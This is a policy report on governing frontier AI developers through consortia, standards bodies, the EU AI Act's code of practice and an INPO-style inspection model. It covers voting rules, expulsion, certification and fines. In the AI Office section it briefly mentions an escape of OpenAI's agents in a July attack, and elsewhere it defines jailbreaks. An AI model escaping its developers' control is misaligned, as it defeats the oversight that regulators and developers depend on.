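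Membership in a consortium can help a board enforce a safety rule. OpenAI's employees had so much leverage over the board in 2023 partly because Microsoft was ready to hire them all. Staff who threaten to leave over a safety rule have less leverage if the other leading developers have adopted the same rule.

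## Setting up a membership body: admission, voting and expulsion

The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023, is the closest thing the AI industry has to an organisation that could hold developers to a shared rule. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the Forum's *Publications* page. The Forum has very little power over what its members build. The founders of a stronger body would face the same choices as the Forum's founders, starting with what kind of legal entity to create.

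### Legal form

Developers can set up their own organisation or start a project inside an existing one. A separate legal entity can hold money, employ staff and sign contracts with its members, so it can also sue a member that breaks a contract. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* describes the Forum as a 501(c)(6) nonprofit, the American tax category for business leagues and chambers of commerce. The category also covers professional football leagues, which fine their teams, so a 501(c)(6) organisation can have strict rules, but the tax category does not provide them.

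Three other AI consortia each belong to a host organisation. The Coalition for Secure AI, which writes guidance on protecting AI systems from attack, is a project of the standards organisation OASIS. The Agentic AI Foundation supports open-source software for AI agents, and the PyTorch Foundation supports a widely used toolkit for building AI models. Both are part of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that looks after shared software.

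A host organisation can make a group's rules harder to undo. *The PyTorch Foundation Charter* (Linux Foundation, 2025) lets the governing board amend it by a two-thirds vote, but only with the Linux Foundation's approval. In a safety consortium with the same arrangement, members who wanted to drop a rule would have to convince an organisation that does not compete with them. However, the host might be reluctant to offend companies whose fees it depends on.

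OASIS's *Open Project Rules* (2022) protect members differently, by allowing a project to clarify or narrow its binding scope but not widen it. A company can therefore join without fearing that a majority will later extend the project to its other activities. But a group that OASIS chartered to write security guidance could not vote itself authority over training runs. Its members would have to start a new project to do that.

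### Who may join

The Frontier Model Forum has three tests for admission, which its *Membership* page set out in 2024. An applicant must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must have a record of safety work. It must also intend to contribute, by taking part in workshops and other activities and by supporting the Forum financially for at least three years.

For the first test, a frontier model is a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. A developer can therefore trail the leaders by most of a year and still qualify. The Forum chose this definition to include companies beyond those with the very best model.

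The safety test depends more on an applicant's paperwork than on its restraint in deploying models. For example, an applicant needs a review process that "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment", but it can pass even if that process has never delayed a model. The membership terms do not mention later checks on whether the process still works.

A strict safety test for admission also excludes the developer that the others most need to bind. But if they admit a careless company, it gains a vote on the rules meant to restrain it. One compromise would be to admit any developer with a sufficiently capable model, require it to follow the rules from the first day, and give it a vote only after a year without a serious breach. A careless company would accept those terms only if it wanted some benefit of membership other than the vote.

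Four of the Forum's six members in December 2025 (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) were among the six companies that signed the White House accord nine months later. Even if the Forum acquired strong powers over its members, it could not enforce the accord against the other two signatories.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have also been planning a body without government oversight, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. In September 2026, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it by early 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that it would set rules for testing and incident reports and certify auditors, but that its enforcement powers remained undefined.

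Its membership was also undecided. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, relayed further details. The planners did not expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or many open-source developers, though the standards could later apply to any of them that built a sufficiently capable model. The new body would set the benchmark for deciding which models need assessment. Some people in the industry feared that this would create a barrier for competitors, especially open-source developers, who might have little say in writing the standards.

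### Money and board seats

Members' fees fund the Forum, whose operating revenue was $2 million in 2024 and $3 million in 2025, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). Split equally among the six members, the 2025 figure would be $500,000 each, a trivial sum for companies of their size. They could easily afford to fund a larger staff or to lose the Forum altogether, though the three-year funding commitment makes it harder for a new member to cut off the money as soon as the staff publish something it dislikes.

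The Forum also manages the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million research fund that its four founders and several philanthropic donors created in 2023. The Meridian Institute ran the fund until the institute began to wind down in 2025. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round of grants and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second. It helped pay for a 322-question test of whether an AI model can help someone solve practical problems in virus research. Developers could use such a test to trigger a joint commitment if they agreed on the threshold score.

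Each of the Forum's six members had one representative on its board in December 2025. Most held policy posts, such as head of global affairs at Anthropic and head of national security policy at OpenAI. A consortium with real powers would need representatives who could commit their companies on the spot, or a rule requiring each company's board to agree in advance to accept the consortium's decisions.

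Other consortia sell seats on their governing boards. The Agentic AI Foundation limits its top tier to eight members, which each get a guaranteed board seat and pay $350,000 a year if they already belong to the Linux Foundation. Gold members pay $200,000 and can nominate candidates for shared seats, while approved nonprofits and universities join free and have no vote. Nalley reported in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* that 97 companies joined the lower paying tiers at the first opportunity. Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced that the foundation had 305 members by October 2026. This arrangement makes it easy to attract members and reach decisions, but a small company would have little reason to accept costly safety rules written mainly by eight large ones.

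Each sponsor of the Coalition for Secure AI is entitled to one vote on its governing board under OASIS's rules. The coalition's *Join us* page lists dues from $2,600 for the smallest companies to $70,000 for premier sponsors. Anyone may contribute to the technical work without paying, according to the coalition's *Mission and Scope*.

A leading developer may refuse to join a body in which it has no more say than any other member. The PyTorch Foundation dealt with this problem when it took over software that Meta had created. For the first year, from September 2022, Meta had 1.2 times as many votes as the other companies' representatives together. If the others had ten votes, Meta had 12 of the 22, or 55 percent. For a year from September 2024, it had 0.8 times as many, or 44 percent of the total. Meta could no longer pass a motion alone, but it could still block any change to the charter.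 Since September 2025 it has had one vote, like every other company.

A safety consortium could offer similar terms to the company with the most capable models. The charter would fix in advance the dates on which the company loses power, so the company would not have to agree again to each loss. It could still resign before the last date.

| | Frontier Model Forum | Coalition for Secure AI | Agentic AI Foundation | PyTorch Foundation |
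|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal home | Its own nonprofit | A project of OASIS | Part of the Linux Foundation | Part of the Linux Foundation |
| Main condition for joining | Frontier models and a safety record | A sponsorship fee | Linux Foundation membership and, for companies, a fee | Linux Foundation membership in good standing |
| Board seats | One per member | One per sponsor, plus experts | Guaranteed for the top tier, shared for the next | One per premier member, up to three for general members |
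| Safety duties over members' own models | As a condition of joining | None | None in the membership terms | None |

The Forum asks more about safety than the other three do. The Coalition for Secure AI's *CoSAI Charter* (2024) keeps members' internal work separate from the project. Google, for example, may contribute material from its own security framework "at its discretion". The coalition's scope also excludes content problems such as misinformation and bias, which probably made it easier for companies that disagree about them to join.

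### What Forum members must do

The Forum's published terms leave almost every decision about a particular model to the company that makes it:

| Subject | What a member must do | What the published terms do not let the Forum order |
|---|---|---|
| Risk policy | Acknowledge publicly that frontier models pose risks, and publish guidelines for assessing and reducing them | Particular danger levels or safeguards |
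| Model reviews | Have a process that could delay or suspend deployment | An actual delay or suspension |
| Research | Support it, including evaluations by third parties | Access for a particular evaluator |
| Information | Nothing; each company decides what to share | Disclosure of a flaw, or the repair of one that another member reports |
| Participation | Take part in activities and provide funding for at least three years | Continued support after that |

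These documents do not state a voting rule or a procedure for expelling a member, though the Forum's bylaws may contain both. The Forum's board oversees its executive director, Chris Meserole. Its staff organise meetings of experts, publish technical reports, manage grants and run a channel for members to exchange confidential information.

That channel is the Forum's most practical achievement. All the members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share three kinds of information. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* defines them. The first is weaknesses in models, such as a "jailbreak", a way of wording a request so that a model ignores its safeguards. The second is threats, such as a group trying to steal a model. The third is "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon.

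Suppose Anthropic discovers a jailbreak that also works on OpenAI's models. The agreement gives it a lawful, secure way to warn OpenAI, but sharing is voluntary, so Anthropic may say nothing. OpenAI may also leave the flaw unfixed. Any firm duties in the agreement probably concern how a recipient handles the information it receives, since the Forum emphasises confidentiality, intellectual property and competition law.

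If sharing is voluntary, companies will probably send fewer reports of dangerous new capabilities than warnings about jailbreaks, although a joint pause would depend on the capability reports. Warning others about a jailbreak does the sender little harm and may prevent a scandal that would hurt the whole industry, whereas a capability report can reveal how advanced the sender's next model is.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, published in February 2026, says that members had shared information of the kinds the agreement covers, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It says they had also used the exchange to develop guidance and test data for handling questions that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. This is good evidence that competitors can exchange sensitive information. But the update does not give the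 number of reports, either in total or by company, so outsiders cannot tell whether every member contributes or some only receive.

The Forum also planned to try voluntary sharing with companies outside its membership, beginning with other frontier developers. In a May 2026 issue brief, it called for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage sharing among developers and with governments (Frontier Model Forum, 2026). Better legal protection would remove one reason for companies to withhold information. A binding version would also have to require companies to report certain findings by a deadline and give someone the right to check what they had withheld.

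### Unanimity, supermajority or a panel

The voting rule determines how many members have to agree before the body can act against one of them. Suppose one of six developers is accused of a breach and only the other five may vote. Each independently reaches the right verdict 80 percent of the time. Alternatively, the consortium could ask three outside experts, each right 90 percent of the time, to decide by majority. The last column shows the sanction needed to deter a breach worth $2 billion if every breach comes to a vote.

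| Votes needed to punish | Chance that a guilty member is punished | Chance that an innocent member is punished | Sanction needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five members | 33% | 0.03% | $6.1 billion |
| Four of five members | 74% | 0.7% | $2.7 billion |
| Three of five members | 94% | 6% | $2.1 billion |
| Two of three experts | 97% | 3% | $2.1 billion |

Unanimity protects members very well against false accusations, but it would let two in three guilty members escape. If the accused could also vote, it would always escape unless it voted against itself. A simple majority catches most breaches, but an innocent developer could reasonably worry that its rivals would outvote it. In practice, the votes would not be independent, because members might all be glad to see a competitor stopped, or all hesitate because they could be accused next.

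OASIS uses a rule between these extremes for its most important decisions. Its *Special Majority* requires at least two-thirds of the voting members to vote yes and no more than a quarter to vote no. In a group of 12, a motion with eight votes in favour passes if three members oppose it and one abstains, but fails if four oppose it. A sizeable minority can therefore stop a decision, while a member that only has doubts can abstain and let it pass.

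Founders also have to decide what happens when a vote fails. If six developers split three to three, training continues under a rule that requires four votes to order a pause, but stops under one that requires four votes to let a model continue after a failed test. The second rule is much safer when delay would do less harm than a catastrophe, but it lets rivals hold up a competitor by withholding their votes.

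An expert panel avoids some of these conflicts of interest, as long as the members cannot replace it whenever they dislike a ruling. The PyTorch Foundation's charter is a useful model because it keeps the governing board out of technical management and requires a four-fifths board vote to remove the lead maintainer of the original PyTorch software. On a six-member board, a four-fifths rule would take five votes, so any two members could block an expert's dismissal. At the Coalition for Secure AI, by contrast, technical committees advise, but OASIS's rules bar the sponsors' board from delegating approval of official releases and specifications.

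The staff need some independence too. If they can open an inquiry only after a vote, a member with a few allies can stop anyone from examining the evidence. A charter could let the executive director begin an inquiry alone and leave any decision on punishment to the members or a panel.

### When the votes contradict each other

Majority voting has a further weakness, which Christian List and Philip Pettit call the discursive dilemma. Suppose three developers have agreed to pause a model if, and only if, it is dangerous and its safeguards are inadequate. They study the same test results and vote:

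| Developer | Is the model dangerous? | Are the safeguards inadequate? | Should it be paused? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each developer's answers are consistent and follow the group's rule, but the group's majority decisions break it. The developers have declared, by two votes to one each time, that the model is dangerous, that its safeguards are inadequate, and that nobody should pause it.

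The simplest remedy is to vote only on the pause. B and C win, so no majority has to accept an action it opposes. But the group then has no agreed reason for its decision. The model's developer does not learn whether to improve its safeguards, and the vote gives little guidance for the next model.

If the developers vote only on the two conditions and let the result follow, they must pause. This follows their agreement and gives a reason everyone can examine. B and C give up more autonomy, because both must accept a pause they consider unnecessary. They also have an incentive to misreport their views. If B falsely votes that the model is harmless, there is no longer a majority on that question and the developers do not have to pause.

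The group could also decide the questions one at a time and treat each decision as settled, but then whoever sets the order can choose the outcome. For example, if the developers first reject the pause and then find the model dangerous, they must call the safeguards adequate to stay consistent, although two of the three think otherwise.

Requiring more than two-thirds support solves the problem. Exactly two-thirds is not enough, because each of the contradictory positions has that much support among the developers. If all three positions passed at the higher threshold, fewer than a third of the members would disagree with each, so at least one member would have to hold all three and contradict the agreed rule, which consistent members never do. OASIS's special majority meets this condition when nobody abstains, since at least three-quarters must then vote yes. However, with such a high threshold,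 the group often reaches no decision. In the example it could establish neither danger nor inadequate safeguards, so training would continue under a rule that requires positive findings.

Members give up the most under delegation. They could let biologists decide whether the model is dangerous and security specialists decide whether the safeguards work. A pause would follow automatically if the model is judged dangerous and the safeguards inadequate. The developers would still control the conditions in the agreement but not how they are applied. Each group would answer only one question, so the contradiction could not arise. This is probably the best remedy for a commitment to pause, since the developers have the strongest reasons to misjudge both questions in their own favour.

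### Resignation, suspension and expulsion

A member that expects to lose a vote can often leave first. PyTorch Foundation members may withdraw on ten business days' notice and owe only the fees they have not yet paid. A sponsor can resign from the governing board of an OASIS project at any time with written notice. These terms suit groups that maintain software, but under similar terms a developer could leave a safety agreement and begin a forbidden training run within a month.

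The notice period for resignation should be longer than the time in which a developer could profit from a breach. If a forbidden training run takes four months, a six-month notice period would keep the developer bound by the rule for the whole run. The charter should also say that resignation does not end an inquiry already under way.

Some contributions stay with the body after a member resigns. OASIS commits to keeping the material in its projects' repositories freely available, and nobody may delete contributions. A company that gives the Coalition for Secure AI a security tool can stop maintaining it but cannot take it back after a dispute. The same rule could cover test data or research money, but not continuing promises about training.

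Suspension lets a group punish a member without losing it. OASIS projects can adopt a rule that representatives who are repeatedly absent lose their vote until they attend again. The penalty is mild, but because it follows from the attendance record, no member has to propose it. A safety consortium could use the same method for other duties that are easy to check. A member that missed the deadline for its test results might lose its vote after 30 days and its access to shared research after 60.

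Even expulsion may cost a developer too little to deter a breach. Suppose a developer values membership at $50 million a year and expects expulsion to last four years, for a total loss of $200 million. If the group catches four in ten breaches, the expected penalty is $80 million, which will not deter a breach worth $2 billion. Membership would have to be worth $1.25 billion a year for expulsion alone to deter it.

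A member expelled from the Forum would lose its voice in the industry's guidance, some reputation and the information that other members share. A large developer can write its own guidance and pay its own researchers. The shared warnings are harder to replace, but withholding them as punishment would be dangerous, because the expelled company's models might remain open to attacks that everyone else knew how to prevent. The Forum's plan to share information with non-members makes sense for safety, but it would make expulsion an even weaker penalty.

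Expulsion also hurts the remaining members. They lose the expelled company's money and information. If the safety rules apply only to members, expulsion frees the company from those rules just after it has shown that it needs them. A group might instead suspend the member's vote and benefits while its duties continue.

The threat of expulsion becomes serious when members cannot easily replace what the group provides. In some industries, exclusion ends a company's access to the market. AI developers could create a weaker form of dependence by pooling their testing facilities, buying insurance together or setting up a certificate that large customers require. Each developer could also pay a deposit on joining, for example $1 billion, and forfeit it if a panel found the developer in serious breach. The deposit would make expulsion a financial penalty even for a member that placed no value on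 its seat.

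## How standards and codes of practice become obligatory

The certificates that large customers require are usually based on standards written by standards bodies. These bodies have permanent staff and strict voting rules, and their votes settle the text of a standard for everyone, but they have no authority to make the companies whose work it describes follow it. A standard becomes obligatory when someone else, such as a legislature, a customer or a court, imposes consequences for ignoring it.

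### An international standard: ISO/IEC 42001

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint committee on information technology, JTC 1, whose subcommittee 42 writes AI standards. Each member country has one vote, held by its national standards body. Google and OpenAI can send experts to the working groups through a national body, but they have no votes of their own.

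The subcommittee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI work. A standard of this kind goes through five stages:

1. A national body proposes it. Two-thirds of the participating countries that vote must agree, and at least five must promise experts.
2. A working group drafts the text, and the subcommittee comments on it until it reaches consensus.
3. All the national bodies vote on the draft over 12 weeks.
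4. They vote again on a final draft, unless the earlier ballot led to no technical changes.
5. ISO and IEC publish the standard.

For ISO/IEC 42001, this took more than three years, from 2020 to December 2023.

Consensus here means that no important group still opposes the text on a substantial issue. It does not require unanimity, and if the subcommittee's leaders are unsure whether they have consensus, they can accept a two-thirds vote instead. In the later ballots, two-thirds of the participating countries' votes must be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against. If 30 participating countries vote and no others do, eight can block a draft that the other 22 support.

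### A European standard: EN 18286

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, places duties on companies that provide "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement. It states the duties in general terms and leaves the technical details to European standards. In May 2023 the European Commission, the EU's executive, asked two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write those standards. The May 2025 meeting of their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, involved more than 300 experts from 24 countries and over 1,000 specialists from national committees, according to CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards*.

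EN 18286, the first standard to emerge, describes the quality management system that Article 17 of the Act requires. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) records that the working group agreed on a draft unanimously on 14 October 2025. A public enquiry, in which national bodies vote and anyone can comment, then ran until 22 January 2026. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, dates the standard's adoption to 12 July 2026. The standard took effect in EU law on 14 October 2026, after the Commission published a decision recognising it. The process took almost three and a half years from the Commission's first request.

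| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Who votes | National standards bodies | National standards bodies |
| Majority | Two-thirds of participating members in favour, no more than a quarter of all votes against | 55 percent of members voting, representing 65 percent of the population of the countries voting |
| Time taken | More than three years | Almost three and a half years |
| What a national body must do afterwards | Nothing | Adopt the standard and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it |
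| What an AI company must do afterwards | Nothing | Nothing |

CEN and CENELEC can require their national members to adopt a standard even if they voted against it, but cannot require AI companies in those countries to follow it.

The work went more slowly than EU lawmakers had planned. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC asked a small group of experts to finish the six most delayed drafts. They also agreed to skip the last formal vote on a standard if the public enquiry was favourable. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that comments from the enquiry would then be considered only in the standard's next version. Several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus, the law firm CMS reported in *Speed vs Safety* (2025). The objection has some force, because companies may build their procedures around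 a flawed standard before an expert's comment on it is considered.

The delay also helped postpone companies' legal duties, even though the standards committee cannot order companies to do anything. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that July moved them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, mentions the delayed preparation of standards in its opening reasons. In October 2026 the Commission proposed cutting the average time for writing a European standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026).

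### Laws that refer to a standard

EU law gives companies a strong reason to use a standard without requiring it. If the Commission publishes a reference to a European standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard gets a "presumption of conformity", which means regulators start by assuming that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A company may use another method, but it then has to show that the method meets those requirements. Most companies would rather follow the standard than pay lawyers and engineers to make that case.

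This effect depends on the European Commission's decision to recognise the standard. In its February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission describes how it checks each standard before recognising it. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as non-voting observers. The Commission can refuse to recognise a poor standard and can write "common specifications" as a substitute, but it cannot rewrite the standard's technical content itself.

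The Commission used this power when it ruled that the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 could not satisfy Article 17, because the standard and the AI Act give "risk" different meanings and have different aims. BSI (2026), the British standards body, compared the two texts and found nothing in ISO/IEC 42001 on reporting serious incidents to authorities. A developer that complies with the international standard must therefore do more to comply with European law.

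A regulator can go further and write a private standard into a binding rule. US federal agencies have done this thousands of times, for example with standards for electrical safety. A company that departs from the standard then breaks the law. This is the most forceful legal route, but the rule may become outdated if it names one edition and the standards body later publishes a better one. California's frontier AI law requires much less, since developers need only explain how they take standards into account.

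### Contracts, certificates and courts

A bank that buys an AI system can make compliance with ISO/IEC 42001 a condition of the purchase. The developer is then contractually bound to comply, and the bank can cancel the contract or claim damages if it doesn't. This requires no government action, but the bank can waive the condition at any time, and people outside the contract usually cannot enforce it.

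Customers rarely want to inspect a developer themselves, so they ask for a certificate. Independent firms, not ISO, issue certificates after an audit, and a national accreditation body normally checks those firms. ISO/IEC 42006, a separate standard published in 2025, sets requirements for firms that certify AI management systems. A certificate usually lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year. If the auditors find a serious failing and the company does not correct it, the certifier can suspend or withdraw the certificate. Anthropic obtained a certificate for its AI management system in January 2025.

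Withdrawing a certificate is a real sanction, and it needs no vote by the developer's rivals. Its size depends on how much business the certificate protects. In the earlier example, a breach worth $2 billion with a 40 percent chance of detection called for a sanction of $5 billion. Suppose a developer makes $10 billion a year in sales under contracts that require the certificate, and would need six months to regain it. It would lose at most $5 billion in sales, and less in profit, so the threat would not be enough to deter the breach.

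An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate also shows only that a company has a sound process for managing AI, including assessing its risks. The standard does not limit how dangerous a model may be, and a company can leave out some of the listed controls if it justifies doing so. A developer could therefore release a model that most experts consider reckless and keep its certificate, if it followed and documented its own procedures. To support a collective commitment, a certificate would need to cover the commitment's own terms, such as which test results require a developer to stop.

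Courts can make a standard matter to companies that never agreed to it. Someone who sues a developer for negligence has to show that it failed to take reasonable care, and a widely used standard is good evidence of what careful companies do. A developer that ignored the standard would have to explain why. Following it helps the developer's defence but does not guarantee a win. In the American case *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Most tug owners did not provide radios, but the court still held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. AI developers therefore cannot protect themselves completely by agreeing on a weak standard. However, negligence suits work only after someone has suffered harm, and they give little guidance on risks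 that have not yet materialised.

### The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI

EN 18286 applies to high-risk systems, not to the general-purpose models that frontier developers train. The AI Act sets separate duties for those models and relies on a code of practice until standards exist. The code is the closest existing example of a collective safety commitment backed by a regulator.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, began the drafting in September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants. Independent experts, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, chaired four working groups. They published three drafts for comment and delivered the final text on 10 July 2025, about two months after the legal deadline. The chairs decided the content without a vote by the participants, and the Commission and a board of member states then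 judged whether the result was adequate. This process was much faster than a standards committee's, but it gave participants less control over the outcome.

Two of the code's three chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to every provider of a general-purpose model. The third, on safety and security, applies only to providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

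By August 2025, the companies that had signed the whole European code included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the EU's AI Act. The first list of signatories included no Chinese developer. Of the six companies that later signed the White House accord, only three had signed the full European code.

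### What the safety and security chapter requires

The chapter contains ten commitments, which together cover a model's life from planning to use:

- The company writes a safety framework and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy.
- It assesses at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model.
- It sets risk tiers for each risk and decides whether the remaining danger is acceptable. It may proceed with development, release or use only if it is.
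- It protects the model against misuse and theft.
- It brings in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or it cannot find any.
- It sends the AI Office a report on each model, normally before release.
- It reports serious incidents by fixed deadlines, which range from two days for a major disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health.

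The text on risk tiers improves on the Seoul commitments, under which companies could set thresholds too vague to check. The relevant measure, quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, requires tiers to be measurable, to refer to what the model can do, and to include at least one tier that the model has not reached. The company still chooses the tiers, but it has to show them to a regulator, who can tell it that they are inadequate.

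The chapter also requires companies to assign responsibility internally. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring those who own it, and providing assurance that the system works. The people in these roles must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. A company would not meet this requirement if, for example, its safety officer could not obtain the chips needed to run a test.

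The code is stricter than the Act in some areas. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that the Act gives little attention to criminals who misuse AI agents, while the code requires extensive measures against misuse.

### What a signature changes

The code is voluntary, but the duties in the Act apply to Meta as much as to Google. A signatory can point to the code to show that it complies, while a company that has not signed must show this by other adequate means. The Commission must take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

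The code is harder to abandon than an ordinary pledge because a company that withdraws its signature still has the legal duties and must explain to the AI Office how it will meet them without the code. The White House accord does not require a company that abandons it to explain itself to anyone.

The code does not create duties between developers, so Google cannot sue OpenAI for breaking it. But any person or company, including a rival developer, can report a suspected breach within the AI Office's remit, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai. Companies that build products on someone else's model have a separate channel, and people who work with AI providers can use a confidential whistleblower tool.

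### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

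A fine of 3 percent of turnover is large, even for a big company, but it may still be too little. The $5 billion fine needed in the earlier example is possible only for a company with a turnover of about $167 billion. The turnover of Google's parent company, Alphabet, is more than twice that, but many developers have far less. The power to take a model off the European market adds to the threat. If a quarter of the gain from the breach comes from Europe, removing that part lowers the necessary fine to $4.5 billion, which is still more than 3 percent of most developers' turnover.

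The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the Office expected providers either to have signed the code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, describes earlier supervision as very cooperative, so the formal requests were a change of tone. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

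These publicly known steps are questions rather than penalties, which is normal for a new regulator's first months, though false answers can lead to a fine. The Office has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) recorded criticism within Europe of the pace and resources of enforcement.

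The escape of OpenAI's agents had already shown how much the Office depends on developers for information. According to 高, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the July attack from a company's blog post. The enforcement powers had not yet taken effect, but OpenAI had signed the code, and the duty to report serious incidents already applied. The Office can now test whether a particular attack meets the legal definition of a serious incident.

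### Who writes the rules

If a standard can determine what the law requires in practice, the people who write it share in public power. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the work on AI standards. In an earlier report, it had classed just over half of JTC 21's members as coming from companies or consultancies. Gardhouse and her co-authors argue that industry's role in writing standards could weaken the limits on AI agents.

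The Commission replied with a survey of the committee's experts, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half. The two counts seem to contradict each other, but they may partly reflect different labels, since a consultant might call himself independent. Outsiders cannot settle the matter because the committee's membership list shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them, and its code of conduct forbids participants from revealing one another's affiliations without consent.

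A headcount would not measure influence in any case. A large company can pay several engineers to attend meetings for years, while consumer groups and trade unions depend on grants. The Commission gives ANEC, the European consumer organisation for standards, about €1.37 million a year and the trade union confederation €366,000 for all their work on standards, not just AI. Even so, smaller interests have gained some important positions. An association of small businesses leads the working group that wrote EN 18286, and ANEC has experts in every working group.

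The Commission defends industry's role by arguing that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes "highly technical profiles and industry expertise". This is a good argument about many of the details, because someone who has never tested a large model will struggle to write a reliable test for one, and a standard that engineers cannot apply protects nobody. It is a weaker argument about how much risk the public should bear, because knowing how often a hiring system makes mistakes does not settle how many are acceptable. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* notes that the drafters must make "broader discretionary choices" about protecting fundamental rights, as well as technical ones.

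On 25 November 2026 the Ombudsman closed the case without finding maladministration, but asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Court of Justice has already ruled that the public must have free access to European standards that form part of EU law. The Commission thinks this does not extend to drafts or minutes, so citizens can read a finished standard without learning who argued for its exceptions.

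## Giving a decentralised body the power to enforce

Some industry bodies, unlike standards committees, can impose costly decisions on companies they do not own. Each gets this power from something its members need to stay in business, such as insurance, a licence or the trust of web browsers.

### INPO and the nuclear operators

American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. They feared that another accident at one plant could shut them all down. Membership is voluntary, but every company licensed to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States belongs. INPO has 22 members, about 375 staff and a budget of about $110 million, according to its latest account of its work, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the plants' licensing body,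 published in 2026. That budget is more than 35 times the Frontier Model Forum's revenue in 2025.

The members' chief executives sit on INPO's board, but teams of specialists inspect the plants. Around 2010 a typical team had 20 people. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and a third came from other companies for that one visit. They spent two weeks at the plant and several more on analysis, and a team returned every two years.

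INPO graded each plant from 1 (the best) to 5. At a yearly conference, its president revealed all the grades to the chief executives in a private room. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain the grade on the spot. A plant graded 5 had to shut down, though none had received that grade since the late 1980s.

Low grades also cost plant owners money, because their jointly owned insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), reads INPO's reports and charges less to insure plants with good grades. A company that left INPO would have to show NEIL that it had found equally strict oversight, and could lose its cover. INPO can suspend a member that ignores it. According to its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), INPO had never needed to do so, but a suspended company would have found it harder to get insurance.

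INPO can also rely on the NRC's power to enforce. When INPO's inspectors find a breach of federal rules, they tell the company first, but INPO must make sure that the NRC learns of it if the company does not report it. From 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where employees were sleeping on the job. The company's response did not satisfy them, and the NRC eventually ordered the plant to shut down. When the company proposed a plan for restarting it, a panel convened by INPO condemned the plan, and several top executives lost their jobs. INPO could not close the plant or dismiss anyone, but its opinion mattered because the NRC could keep the plant closed.

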